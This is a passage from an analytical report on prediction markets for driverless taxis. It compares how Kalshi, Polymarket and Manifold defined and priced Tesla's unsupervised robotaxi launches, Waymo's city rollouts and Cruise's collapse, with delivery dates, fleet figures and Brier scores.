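| March 31, 2026 | Not yet open | 29% (January 12) | No reported price | Unconfirmed | 0.08 if No; 0.50 if Yes |
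| June 30, 2026 | 44% (January 12) | No reported price | No reported price | Unconfirmed | 0.19 if No; 0.31 if Yes |

If the June 2026 contract paid out, January's 44% was too low and scored almost as badly as the earlier 59%. The series would then include one forecast that was much too optimistic and one that was much too pessimistic, which doesn't fit Miller's view that traders consistently expect too much from Tesla in the near term. If it did not pay out, the record fits his view better, and the later 71% forecast has a very poor score of 0.50.

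His explanation, that traders worry about technology when regulators are the real obstacle, is as doubtful here as it was for the June 2025 launch, because Musk described technical problems. In November 2025 Musk said Tesla might still need a few months to solve unsupervised driving, and in April 2026 he blamed difficult intersections for the slow release to owners. Regulators matter more for a market that requires self-driving in California, as Manifold's market on owners did.

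### People who bet against Musk

Some traders regularly bet that Musk won't do what he says. *People Are Making Thousands on Betting Websites* (Small, 2026) profiles David Bensoussan, who made more than $36,000 on 12 bets related to Musk. One was that Tesla would miss its December 31 deadline for unsupervised software. He also bet, correctly, that Musk would not buy MSNBC. He bet nearly $10,000 that Musk would not form a new political party and made about $1,000, a 10% return.

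His winnings from the Tesla bet alone are not public, and they would depend heavily on when he bought. He won an average of about $3,200 on his other eleven bets. To win that much on the Tesla contract, he would have needed to bet about $2,200 on June 30, when "No" cost 41 cents, or about $42,500 on the morning of December 14, when it cost 93 cents. A bet against Musk would have won on either date, but only the June price was badly wrong.

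Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, concludes that people are "way better off betting against whatever timeline Musk claims about self-driving". Musk has missed nearly all of his dates, so the advice to doubt them is sound. It is incomplete as advice about markets, because traders also know his record and already factor it into the price. Selling "Yes" is profitable on average only if the price is still too high despite this adjustment.

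Bensoussan's success doesn't establish that it is. Every contract has winners, whichever way it resolves, and journalists naturally write about them. Sanqo had earlier made a 187% profit on Polymarket's contract for a robotaxi launch by October 31, presumably by betting on Tesla. A reporter could have used that trade to show that the skeptics were losing money.

A long run of wins is also weaker evidence of skill when each bet is against something unlikely. Bensoussan's 10% return on the political party bet means he paid about 91 cents for "No", so he had about a 91% chance of winning if the market was perfectly calibrated. Someone with no skill who made 12 unrelated bets at that price would win all of them about a third of the time. Bensoussan also bet that Musk *would* leave his White House job in May, so part of his profit may come from judging correctly what Musk would do, as well as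 what he wouldn't.

A test for general bias would take every contract on a Musk deadline, including those he met, and compare the prices at a fixed time before the deadline with the results. If the contracts traded at 40 cents on average and only 25% paid out, it would take about 43 unrelated contracts for that gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck. Small counts 53 markets about Musk on Polymarket and 46 on Kalshi, but many of them have nothing to do with deadlines, and others repeat the same event on a second exchange or with a later date.

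## How Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold judged the same Tesla service

Tesla introduced its driverless service in stages between December 2025 and November 2026, and several of those stages could be considered the launch that people had bet on. Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all had markets on the service, but different stages qualified under their rules.

### From a few cars to eight cities

In December 2025 Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. On January 22, 2026, seven months after the service opened, it began offering the public rides without a safety monitor. Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had announced the change for only "a few" cars. The next day the Manifold user dreev looked for examples. In *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, he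 wrote that empty cars were known to have picked up customers at least five times and that most rides still had a monitor. A little later a Manifold trader counted six unsupervised cars among the 51 active in Austin.

Tesla took the driverless service to Dallas and Houston in April and extended it across the Austin metropolitan area in June. By July it was also running in Miami, Orlando and Tampa. On September 3 Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. According to Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla arrive à San Antonio, huitième ville du service* (2026), Fort Worth followed on November 2 and San Antonio a week later. On November 11 Tesla announced 24-hour service in all eight cities. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026) notes that the company didn't say how many cars would run at night or whether every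 night ride would be without an employee.

Most of the growth came late in the year:

| Date in 2026 | Miles without a safety monitor since January 22 | Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | No figure | 42 |
| Late July | 380,000 | No figure |
| Early September | 1 million | 420 |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 739 (October 9) |
| October 25 | 3.6 million | 970 |
| November 25 | No figure | 1,556 |

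The first two mileage figures come from Tesla's announcements, collected in Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The October figures come from Tesla's first safety report on the service, summarized in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Only about 12% of the miles through October 18 were driven in the first six months. Austin accounts for 68% of the total, and the three Florida cities together for 5%.

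Some of these miles may not have been taxi rides. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* noted in September that Tesla hadn't said whether its first million miles included testing. It also said that ordinary Tesla robotaxis often still had safety monitors, whereas Teslarati reports that Tesla had removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

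The registrations are an even rougher guide to the size of the service. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) explains that the state lists the cars a company may run, which can include cars in testing or temporarily out of use. In early November, when the register held about 1,300 Teslas, UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026) cited TechCrunch figures of more than 400 cars in Austin, 24 in Fort Worth and five in Miami. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported more than 50 Cybercabs parked on a Dallas lot that month, before any had carried the public in the city. By November 25, Tesla Mag (2026) found, the register had grown to 1,556 cars, 37 times the number in late May, but the number of cars picking people up grew by a smaller, unknown factor.

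### What each site required

Kalshi's contract paid out if Tesla released unsupervised FSD to the public before a stated date. The software had to drive on public roads without a human driver supervising it or needing to intervene. A paid robotaxi service was enough. The terms set no minimum number of cars, rides or cities.

Polymarket's rules were nearly identical to Kalshi's, except that the capability had to be "broadly accessible". The wording that Struct reproduces also allows remote monitoring for emergencies, as long as nobody supervises continuously, whereas Kalshi's terms don't mention remote staff.

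The Manifold user dreev created and judged a market on whether Tesla launched Level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025. Its traders were betting on how capable the software was on August 31, 2025, and a public service was only part of the evidence.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold, Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How public | Available for public use | "Broadly accessible" | Open to at least ten riders Tesla hadn't picked, with intent to grow |
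| Employee in the car | Not if the service needs a licensed driver watching or ready to take over | Not if the employee must supervise or stay ready to intervene | Allowed if the car would be safe without the employee |
| Remote staff | Not mentioned | Emergencies only | May advise the car, but not supervise or drive it |
| Who decides | Kalshi, from listed news outlets, Tesla and Musk | UMA token holders if traders dispute the outcome, from credible reporting | The market's creator |
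| When | As soon as the event happens | When the event happens or the deadline passes | When enough evidence comes out |

Kalshi's terms include a clause under which a car qualifies "in practical terms" if it operates without anyone in the driver's seat. Read alone, this clause would cover the June 2025 service, since the monitor sat on the passenger side. The sentence before it rules out human supervision, so the more natural reading excludes the service, but a "Yes" bettor could have argued otherwise. Polymarket's rules contain a similar clause, but they also ban anyone who must stay ready to intervene, which makes that argument much harder to win.

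### January 22 on Kalshi and Polymarket

The January rides were strong evidence for "Yes" on Kalshi. Tesla was selling rides to the public in cars with no employee inside. Bloomberg and Musk, both on Kalshi's list of sources, reported the rides the same day. The pilot's tiny scale didn't matter, because Kalshi's terms exclude pilots only if they require a licensed driver to be present and monitoring the car. The terms also bring a contract's expiration forward once the event has happened. A trader who read the terms this way could have paid close to $1 for "Yes" on January 22, whatever the contract's deadline.

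The same trader had good reason to pay much less on Polymarket. Tesla had perhaps half a dozen unsupervised cars in one city, and customers had no way to ask for one, so it was doubtful whether the capability was broadly accessible. Polymarket's contract for June 30 traded at around 70% in early 2026. If Kalshi's contract was worth 100 cents and Polymarket's 70, the 30-cent difference reflected doubt about access and remote staff. It had little to do with whether a Tesla could drive across Austin by itself, which both groups of traders had seen it do.

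Buying "Yes" on Polymarket and "No" on Kalshi would not guarantee a profit from a 30-cent gap like this, because both bets would lose if Kalshi counted the January rides and Polymarket never found the service broad enough.

It is unconfirmed whether Kalshi settled any of its dated contracts on the basis of the January rides. The best argument against doing so is that most customers still got a car with a safety monitor, so they could get an unsupervised ride only by luck. The creator of another Tesla market on Manifold found the rides sufficient for his own question. He asked for a second source, got one when TechCrunch updated its article, and resolved the market to "Yes".

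"Broadly accessible" can mean that Tesla lets anyone ride or that an ordinary person can expect to get a car. The service probably met the first meaning by June 2026, when it covered the whole Austin area, and arguably earlier. It's hard to see how it met the second before the autumn, since Tesla had only 42 cars on the Texas register in late May. Even in November, five cars in Miami could hardly have served many people. A trader could have predicted Tesla's fleet perfectly without knowing which meaning would decide her contract.

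### Manifold's attempt to judge the software

Dreev opened his market before the June 2025 launch. In AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, he predicted that no Level 4 service would open in Austin in June, July or August, though he admitted he had previously lost play money by underestimating Musk. Traders therefore had to trust a judge who had publicly taken a side. He promised to explain his thinking and to ensure a fair ruling if his own bets gave him a conflict of interest.

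His rules originally let Tesla meet the public-launch condition by serving "even 10 members of the public". Manifold's *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025) shows that Tesla then launched with riders it had picked, and he added "non-handpicked". He later changed the title from asking whether Tesla would launch such a service to asking whether "we" would conclude that it had. He eventually accepted that the service was public enough, which left only the question of supervision.

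Electrek (2025), a critic of Tesla, argued that the company had moved the supervisor to the passenger seat purely for appearances, and that this made the cars less safe because someone in the driver's seat can steer away from danger as well as stop the car.

A commenter on Manifold argued from the SAE standard that Tesla's service had to be either Level 2, with the monitor supervising, or Level 4, with the monitor as a precaution. Level 3 needs a person who can take over when the car requests it, and a monitor in the passenger seat can't do that. In AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, dreev noted that the way Tesla filed its crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) amounted to claiming at least Level 3 with no human operator. With Level 3 ruled out, that implies Level 4.

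But SAE levels depend on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. If dreev had applied the standard literally, Tesla could have made the market resolve in its backers' favor by declaring its intentions for the system. He instead required the car, without help, to be about as safe as a human driver. If a robotaxi would have hit a child who ran into the road unless its monitor intervened, he counted it as needing the monitor, even if no child ever ran into the road.

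In January 2026 dreev distinguished two kinds of button that the monitor might have. If pressing the button braked the car immediately to prevent a crash, the monitor was supervising and the car probably wasn't Level 4. If pressing it only made the car stop as soon as it safely could, the software was still in control and the car could still be Level 4.

The best early evidence of what the monitor's on-screen button did came from the incident with the reversing UPS truck. Molla reported in *Human safety monitor had to intervene during an autonomous Tesla robotaxi ride* that the car stopped in its lane when the monitor pressed the button. The button therefore seems more like a brake than a request to pull over, although a car moving slowly toward a parking space would stop quickly either way.

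Later evidence favored Tesla somewhat. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026), dreev wrote that the monitors turned out to be unable to prevent incidents at driving speed. He thought they might still have prevented many parking accidents, and took that possibility more seriously after his family's Tesla reversed into a concrete pillar.

Tesla could also have been supervising its cars remotely. Dreev's benchmark was Waymo, whose remote staff answer queries from the car and can move it themselves only in rare cases and at very low speed. He suspected Tesla of relying on more remote help than that. In early 2026, another trader posted a video of an unsupervised robotaxi going back and forth in a construction zone while the passenger talked to customer support. Nobody seemed to be driving it remotely, since a person would have backed it out. Dreev could not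 explain this and conceded that secret remote supervision now seemed much less likely.

Tesla's detailed crash reports became available in May. They covered 17 incidents over roughly 2 million miles in Austin, and AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026) describes two in which remote operators were driving. In July 2025 an operator took over a stopped car at the monitor's request and drove it across the road, over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another scraped a construction barrier at 9 mph. The crashes proved that Tesla could drive its cars remotely, but also suggested that its operators weren't good enough to have been secretly running the service by remote control.

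Dreev then found a letter from Tesla to Senator Edward Markey. According to the letter, nobody watches the cars remotely in real time, but a stopped car can hand control to an operator, who may drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's limit is 2 mph, and Waymo has never used this ability on the road. If the letter is accurate, Tesla's remote staff did not supervise the driving, though they sometimes drove a car themselves, only after the software could not continue.

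### Which tests the service passed

Because he couldn't see inside the cars, dreev proposed several indirect tests over the following months. He gave Tesla until June 22, 2026, a year after the launch, to become open about remote operation, and said he would presume a "No" if it didn't.

| Test | Evidence by mid-2026 | Favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors gone within a year | Tesla began removing them in January, but dreev wrote in July that some cars still had them | No, if one remaining monitor is enough |
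| Openness about remote staff and crashes | Detailed crash reports and the letter to Markey | Yes |
| Roughly exponential growth in miles during the first year | Fewer paid miles in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first | No |
| About as safe as a human driver | Five or six at-fault accidents in about 2 million miles | Yes, weakly |
| Same system as in August 2025 | Musk said that November that autonomy was solved "or within a few months" of it | No |

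Tesla's safety record looked better once detailed crash reports were available. The raw count had looked terrible in February, when DSHR's Blog (2026) relayed an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, with a monitor in the car throughout. Dreev thought then that Tesla's record might rule out Level 4 by itself. The detailed reports showed that in seven of the 17 incidents, another vehicle had hit a robotaxi that was stopped or creeping forward. His new count works out to one at-fault accident every 330,000 to 400,000 miles, compared with one every 100,000 to 500,000 for human drivers, depending on what counts as an accident. Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles to settle how safe they are.

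Dreev changed his mind about Tesla in May. He put its latest software between Level 3 and Level 4 in good conditions, and had started reading books in the driver's seat. But his market was about the software of August 2025. A trader cited an analysis in which the robotaxis' distance between incidents rose from 40,000 miles in October to 417,000 in February. The analysis left out parking dents and collisions with stationary robotaxis, and dreev questioned its mileage. If it is even roughly right, the cars that did well in 2026 were much better than the ones his market covered.

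He had foreseen this problem. One outcome he listed for his traders was that Tesla would fake its autonomy until it achieved it, leaving no proof of the faking, and he expected that outcome to be the hardest to judge. By February he had decided that the answer would still be "No" if Tesla reached Level 4 only in January 2026.

### Betting on the judge

Saved copies of the market and dreev's newsletter give these prices:

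| Date | Price of "Yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Summer 2025, around Tesla's Bay Area launch | 19% |
| October 13, 2025 | 4% |
| October 29, 2025 | 13% |
| December 6, 2025 | 11% |
| December 14, 2025 | 10% |
| March 8, 2026 | 9% |
| April 19, 2026 | 11% |
| May 9, 2026 | 9% |

In AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, dreev described the price as "down to" 19%. It had been as high as 31% at some point that summer. Both figures are well below the 59% price of Polymarket's contract on unsupervised FSD at the end of June, but that contract gave Tesla four more months and didn't depend on a skeptic's opinion of the software.

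From October onward, traders were forecasting what dreev would conclude about a deadline that had already passed, so the tripling of the price between October 13 and October 29 can't reflect any new chance of meeting it. The January rides seem to have had little lasting effect, since "Yes" traded at 10% in December and 9% in March. That was sensible, because the rides were good evidence that Tesla had nearly solved the problem by January but weak evidence that it had done so by August. If anything, Tesla's need for almost five more months to remove a single monitor suggests that it had not.

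A price of 9% eight months after the deadline still looks high, given dreev's tests. Some of it was probably due to uncertainty about the judge, and some may have remained because nobody wanted to tie up 91 mana for months to win 9.

The market was still open on May 9, and its final resolution is unconfirmed. Under dreev's rules, "No" was much more likely than "Yes", because Musk's statement in November was hard to reconcile with the system having been ready in August. A "No" would give the 19% forecast a Brier score of 0.04 and the 31% forecast 0.10. A "Yes" would give them 0.66 and 0.48.

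Resolving a market slowly, as Dreev did, has an advantage over Kalshi's faster approach. Kalshi ignores revisions to its sources' reporting after a contract expires, so if it had paid out in January and Tesla's remote staff had later turned out to be driving the cars, the payout would have stood. Dreev kept his market open long enough to learn about the fence and the letter to Markey. But a bet on a single summer took at least ten months to resolve, and the criteria kept growing while people were trading.

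### How late was Tesla?

Musk had promised that paid, unsupervised rides would begin in Austin in June 2025, and many contracts used the end of that year as their deadline. How late Tesla was, measured from either date, depends on what counts as delivering those rides.

| What counts as delivery | Date | After June 22, 2025 | After December 31, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid rides with an empty driver's seat | June 22, 2025 | None | Six months early |
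| Public rides with no employee in the car | January 22, 2026 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| Driverless service in a second city | April 2026 | 10 months | Under 4 months |
| Unsupervised service across the Austin area | June 2026 | About 12 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Round-the-clock service in eight cities | November 11, 2026 | Nearly 17 months | Over 10 months |

A market with a numerical threshold would fall somewhere in the middle. One on Manifold required 10,000 fully driverless rides by the end of 2025 and resolved to "No". Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026, which would average 38 miles per ride if it had given only 10,000 rides. City taxi rides are much shorter than that, so Tesla had probably passed the threshold by then, perhaps about half a year late.

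The fairest estimate of the delay for an Austin service is between seven months and a year. The January 2026 rides were the first to match Musk's description, but they used only a handful of cars, which is closer to a demonstration than a taxi service. By June 2026, people across the Austin area could use the service. Requiring eight cities and night service would hold Tesla to more than Musk promised for June 2025.

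The definition also affects how overoptimistic the traders look. Someone who paid 59 cents on June 30, 2025 for unsupervised FSD by the end of the year, and who thought the chance was the same every month, should have expected an average wait of about seven months. Her forecast implied a 37% chance of waiting at least until January 22, 2026, a 17% chance of waiting a full year, and a 9% chance of waiting until November 11, 2026. If the January rides count, her forecast was unremarkable. If only the November service counts, she may have been unlucky, but she was more likely too optimistic. Her contract required broad access, so using the January date makes her forecast look better than it was.

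Yet no reasonable definition would have saved her money. Tesla had not given the public a single ride without a monitor by December 31, so "No" was right under both Kalshi's and Polymarket's wording. Among contracts that expired in 2025, the definition mattered mainly where it might allow a monitor. In September 2025, traders were pricing Polymarket's October robotaxi contract as a near-certain "Yes" while its contract on unsupervised FSD was heading for "No", although both concerned the same few cars in Austin. For contracts with deadlines in the first half of 2026, the wording could decide the outcome.

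Tesla did not meet Musk's most ambitious promise from this period under any of these definitions. In July 2025 he told investors that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). In November 2026 the service was in eight cities in Texas and Florida, which together have about a sixth of the US population.

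## Markets on expansion to new cities: Tesla in California, Waymo and Cruise

In July 2025, Musk promised that Tesla would give half the US population autonomous rides by the end of the year, which would have required expanding far beyond Austin. Bloomberg reported that Tesla planned to expand quickly to California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida. Even a service open to every resident of those four states and Texas would have reached less than a third of the country. Sherwood News' *What we now know about Tesla’s Austin robotaxi launch this year* reported a vaguer promise from Musk that spring, that robotaxis would reach "many other cities" by the end of the year.

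Tesla finished 2025 with paid rides in two metropolitan areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 3% of Americans live there, and every ride had an employee in the car. In Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025), 32 people on a public forecasting site predicted the year-end count, with safety drivers allowed. The final crowd forecast gave 57% to the correct answer, "2 or 3". The crowd thought a lower count was more likely than a higher one, giving 32% to one area or none and 11% to four or more. But the final forecast is a poor guide to what they believed when the question opened in May.

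### Tesla in California

A company needs permission from two agencies to run driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive themselves, and it issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in them. Tesla did not need comparable approval when it launched in Texas.

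On July 9, 2025, Musk said Tesla would bring its robotaxis to the Bay Area in "a month or two" and was just waiting for regulators. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi is coming to California*, Tesla had a ride-hailing permit, but only for cars with human drivers. It needed three more permits to offer the service it ran in Austin. The DMV told Reuters that, as of July 10, Tesla had not applied to test or deploy driverless cars.

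Polymarket had a contract on whether Tesla would publicly launch a self-driving taxi service in California by December 31, 2025. "Yes" traded at over 30% in late June and fell to 18.5% in July after Musk's comment. Only three weeks earlier, his post about the June contract had tripled that contract's price. The approaching deadline explains almost none of the July fall, since nearly six months remained. By then, traders had seen Tesla launch with a monitor in every car, and the DMV's statement had contradicted Musk's account of the delay.

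The late-June price was still hard to justify. Polymarket's contract on unsupervised FSD anywhere by the same deadline stood at 59% on June 30, and a driverless service in California would almost certainly have satisfied it too. Together, the two prices implied that if Tesla launched unsupervised FSD anywhere by then, it had about an even chance of doing so in California, where it hadn't applied for the permits. Electrek's editor saw an opportunity and wrote on June 30 that he "threw some money" into the California market because of the testing that the state requires.

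Tesla started carrying passengers in the Bay Area that summer, with an employee in the driver's seat supervising FSD. The Polymarket contract required a service open to the public "without a human driver actively controlling the vehicle", so a "Yes" bettor could have argued that an employee who only supervises isn't actively controlling the car. Traders didn't accept this argument. Struct shows about $2 million in volume from 1,929 traders, with the last trades at 99.9 cents for "No". Good Judgment Open did count the Bay Area as a Tesla city.

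In November 2025, Polymarket listed a second California contract with the same wording and a deadline of June 30, 2026. "Yes" was at 17% when Miller wrote about it on April 7 and at 13% on May 13, according to a saved copy of Polymarket's *Will Tesla launch robotaxis in California by June 30?* (2025). By May 18 it was at 11% with six weeks left, which is equivalent to about 8% a month, compared with about 6% a month in late June 2025. The price had fallen only because the deadline was closer. A trader who bought "No" at 89 cents would have made 12% in six weeks.

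Few people were trading by then. Orrery's *Will Tesla launch robotaxis in California by June 30?*, a page that tracks Polymarket data, shows no trades in the previous day and only $6,300 in open offers. On May 15 the quoted price dropped 41 points in an hour, to 13 cents. In seven other hours that day it dropped by 13.5 to 18.5 points, each time to between 11 and 14 cents. Someone was presumably placing and withdrawing offers in a nearly empty market. A critic who cited that morning's high of 54 cents would be citing the opinion of very few people.

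The formal resolution is unconfirmed, but "No" was the correct answer under the rules because Tesla's driverless service still operated only in Texas and Florida in November 2026.

Miller's view that traders neglect regulation fits California better than it fits Texas. According to a machine-written summary on Polymarket's page, which deserves some caution, California requires 50,000 supervised test miles, and Tesla's reported autonomous miles for 2025 were zero. But regulators weren't delaying an application. Tesla could have started testing and chose not to, though a hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in five days. It may have doubted that its software would pass, or it may have wanted to avoid publishing how often humans had to take over. California requires that disclosure, and Electrek says Tesla has avoided it for years.

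### Waymo's staged launches

Waymo opens a city in stages. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Dallas* (2026) describes an announcement, then testing, then a limited service, then a service for everyone. Any of these stages can lead to a headline about a launch, and months can pass between the limited service and the service for everyone.

Waymo opened to everyone in Los Angeles in November 2024. It began carrying Austin passengers through Uber in March 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo's driverless cars to hit Dallas roads soon* (2025), and was in Atlanta by that summer. It had promised both launches for early 2025, so Austin was on time and Atlanta was slightly late. Newsday (2025) reported that Dallas, Miami and Washington would follow in 2026.

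Polymarket listed contracts on individual Waymo cities in November 2025, with a deadline of June 30, 2026. The general public had to be able to hail a car through an official app, and the rules excluded "invite-only service". A saved copy of Polymarket's *Which cities will Waymo launch in by June 30?* gives these prices for mid-May, about seven weeks before the deadline:

| City | "Yes" |
| --- | --- |
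| Miami | 100% |
| Nashville | 93% |
| Dallas | 81% |
| Denver | 10% |
| Las Vegas | 9% |
| New York | 6% |
| London | 4% |
| Detroit | 3% |
| Washington | 3% |

Miami's 100% was not a forecast, because Waymo had opened to everyone there and in Orlando on April 15.

The Dallas market was a real forecast, and it was badly wrong. Waymo had promised driverless rides in the city for early 2026, and on February 24 it began offering them in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback*, 2026). But riders needed an invitation until August 4, when Waymo dropped the waiting list (Fox 26 Houston, *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends*, 2026). Nearly 150,000 people had used the service by then, but none of their rides counted under the market's rules. Anyone who had paid 81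 cents for "Yes" should therefore have lost the full amount, even though Waymo kept its promise.

TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in March that the new cities should open to everyone "later this year". A trader in mid-May who was certain that Dallas would open by December 31, and who thought every remaining day equally likely, would have set the price at about 20%, because only 47 of those 231 days fell before the market's deadline. Orlando had moved from invitations to open access in 50 days, which was some reason to go higher. But Dallas had already been running on invitations for 79 days, and it eventually took 161 days to open to everyone.

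Some buyers may not have known that Dallas was still closed to the public. A machine-written summary shown beside the contract's rules listed the city among Waymo's "recent public rollouts", although the rules excluded invitation-only service. The correct information was easy to find, since 9to5Google (2026) had explained in April that Waymo was admitting riders in its early-access cities on a rolling basis. But only about $27,000 had been traded on Dallas, so traders could make little money by correcting the price. In one late-May trade listed by Struct, someone bought five "No" shares at 26 cents each, risking $1.30 to win $3.70.

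Nashville's price changed much more, with "Yes" falling from 94 cents in late May to 38 cents in a June 8 copy of Accrue's *Will Waymo launch in Nashville by June 30 2026?*. Traders may have noticed that riders there still needed invitations, but neither the reason for the fall nor the market's resolution is confirmed. By June 12 the market was barely functioning. Struct shows that one account bought five "Yes" shares at 21 cents and sold them about an hour later at 53 cents, for a profit of $1.63.

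Traders were right to give the other cities little chance. In July Waymo was still preparing driverless operations in Denver and Las Vegas, and Quartz (2026) reported that the London launch was still to come that year. New York, Detroit and Washington weren't among the ten cities Waymo served in March, and there is no sign that any of them opened by June. These six contracts averaged about 6%, which is roughly what one would expect for events that traders consider very unlikely but won't tie up money to bet against.

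Polymarket also let people bet on the number of Waymo cities on June 30. Around May 12, BetaPoly's *How many cities will Waymo operate in by June 30?* showed 37% on eleven and 18% on twelve or more. Waymo served ten US cities in March and later added Nashville, which makes eleven if invitation-only cities count. If they don't, Dallas is excluded and the total was at most ten, barring an unreported launch, so more than half of the probability was on totals that were too high. The market's resolution is unconfirmed.

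A similar market on how many cities Waymo will operate in at the end of 2026 explicitly excludes invitation-only service. In late July, Orrery's *Will Waymo operate in 12-15 cities on December 31 2026?* showed prices for twenty or more cities adding up to about 51%, in line with Waymo's goal of over twenty. To reach twenty, Waymo would have had to at least double its number of fully open cities in five months. Very little money was behind these prices, and the market doesn't resolve until December 31.

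On December 16, 2025, Manifold users gave an 88% chance that a driverless Waymo ride between San Francisco and the Palo Alto area would be available by the end of the year, but only a 9% chance for one between San Francisco and Oakland. Both figures appear on the page for Manifold's *Will I be able to complete a 10+ hour trip*, whose creator wanted to order a driverless taxi from Mountain View to somewhere ten hours' drive away. That market was still at 3%, with two weeks left and no such service available.

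### Cruise

In the summer of 2023 Cruise seemed as likely as Waymo to bring driverless taxis to new cities. Cruise had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. On August 10 California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry paying passengers around San Francisco like any other taxi service. Fortune reported that about ten Cruise cars stalled on two narrow streets the next night, while others blocked traffic near a music festival. Cruise blamed the festival for overloading the wireless network, which suggests that its cars depended heavily on their connection to remote staff.

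On October 2 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon halted its driverless cars in other states too. It later returned to the road on a small scale. *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Service in Dallas Next Year*, published by Dallas Innovates, includes a photograph of a Cruise car in downtown Dallas in June 2024 and says that Cruise "almost launched" there. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

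A shutdown like this reduces the total in a contract that counts the cities with a service *on* a given date, but it doesn't affect a contract that pays if a company launches *by* a given date, as long as the launch has already happened. Traders who forecast such a total in mid-2023 by adding up announced launches would have included cities that Cruise then abandoned.

### Ten world cities by January 2025

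Manifold's *Will at least 10 world cities have a generally available self-driving taxi* was a market of the second type. It had opened by March 2022 and concerned the number of qualifying cities on January 1, 2025, so trading was open throughout Cruise's collapse. Each city needed more than 300,000 inhabitants and a taxi service with no "test, backup or remote human driver". The service had to let anyone register and order a ride, though a shortage of cars was acceptable, and it couldn't be a restricted experiment.

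Waymo's service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles could count toward the ten cities. Its launches in Austin and Atlanta came a few months too late, and Cruise's cars in Texas were no longer available. The other cities therefore had to be in China, where Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. In mid-2024 one trader reached exactly ten by adding Wuhan, Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chongqing and Guangzhou, as well as Mesa, a suburb of Phoenix. He thought Apollo Go's website supported counting at least four more cities.

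Other traders doubted that the Chinese cities met the criteria. One argued that Apollo Go relied on extensive remote help, probably more than Waymo did. The trader with the list replied that someone who monitors a car or responds to its queries isn't a remote driver. This disagreement mattered more than whether any single city qualified, because a strict ruling would have disqualified every Chinese city and perhaps Waymo's too.

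In Wuhan, passengers got either a driverless car or one with a driver, depending on the route, according to a secondhand account that a trader posted. By that account, the driverless area was about a quarter of the service area, which covered three quarters of the city, so it made up roughly a fifth of Wuhan. The market's creator said that a city with "a good chance" of a human driver would have to be a "no", but that a rare exception would be fine. He asked for suggestions for a sensible rule.

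Nobody had settled how to treat waiting lists either. One trader considered them a supply constraint, which the criteria allowed, and pointed out that 300,000 people had already ridden in Waymo's San Francisco cars. Polymarket's later rules for Dallas took the opposite approach. At least two traders, one holding "No" and one holding "Yes", sold their shares because they found the criteria too uncertain.

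A copy from November 30, 2024, one month before the deadline, shows the market with 411 traders and a price of 73%. Its final resolution is unconfirmed. That price would have a Brier score of 0.07 if the market resolved "Yes" and 0.53 if it resolved "No". The written criteria favor "No", because reaching ten cities required either counting six Chinese services and a Phoenix suburb generously, or including several more Chinese cities with little independent evidence. But the creator had also said he really cared about whether robotaxis were "widely deployed in non-experimental setting", and a judge who followed that aim could reasonably have ruled "Yes". Much of the 73% must have reflected how traders expected him to rule.

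### Whether the errors cluster on Tesla

Where Polymarket's or Manifold's formal resolution is unconfirmed but the facts are clear, the table gives the outcome that the rules required.

| Market | Price and time before the deadline | Outcome under the rules | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla in California by December 31, 2025 | Over 30%, six months | No | Over 0.09 |
| | 18.5%, under six months | No | 0.03 |
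| Tesla in California by June 30, 2026 | 17%, three months | No | 0.03 |
| | 11%, six weeks | No | 0.01 |
| Tesla in two or three metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 | 57%, at the close | Yes | 0.18 |
| Waymo in Miami by June 30, 2026 | 100%, after it had opened | Yes | 0, but not a forecast |
| Waymo in Nashville by June 30, 2026 | 93%, seven weeks | Unconfirmed | 0.005 if Yes; 0.86 if No |
| | 38%, three weeks | Unconfirmed | 0.38 if Yes; 0.14 if No |
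| Waymo in Dallas by June 30, 2026 | 81%, seven weeks | No | 0.66 |
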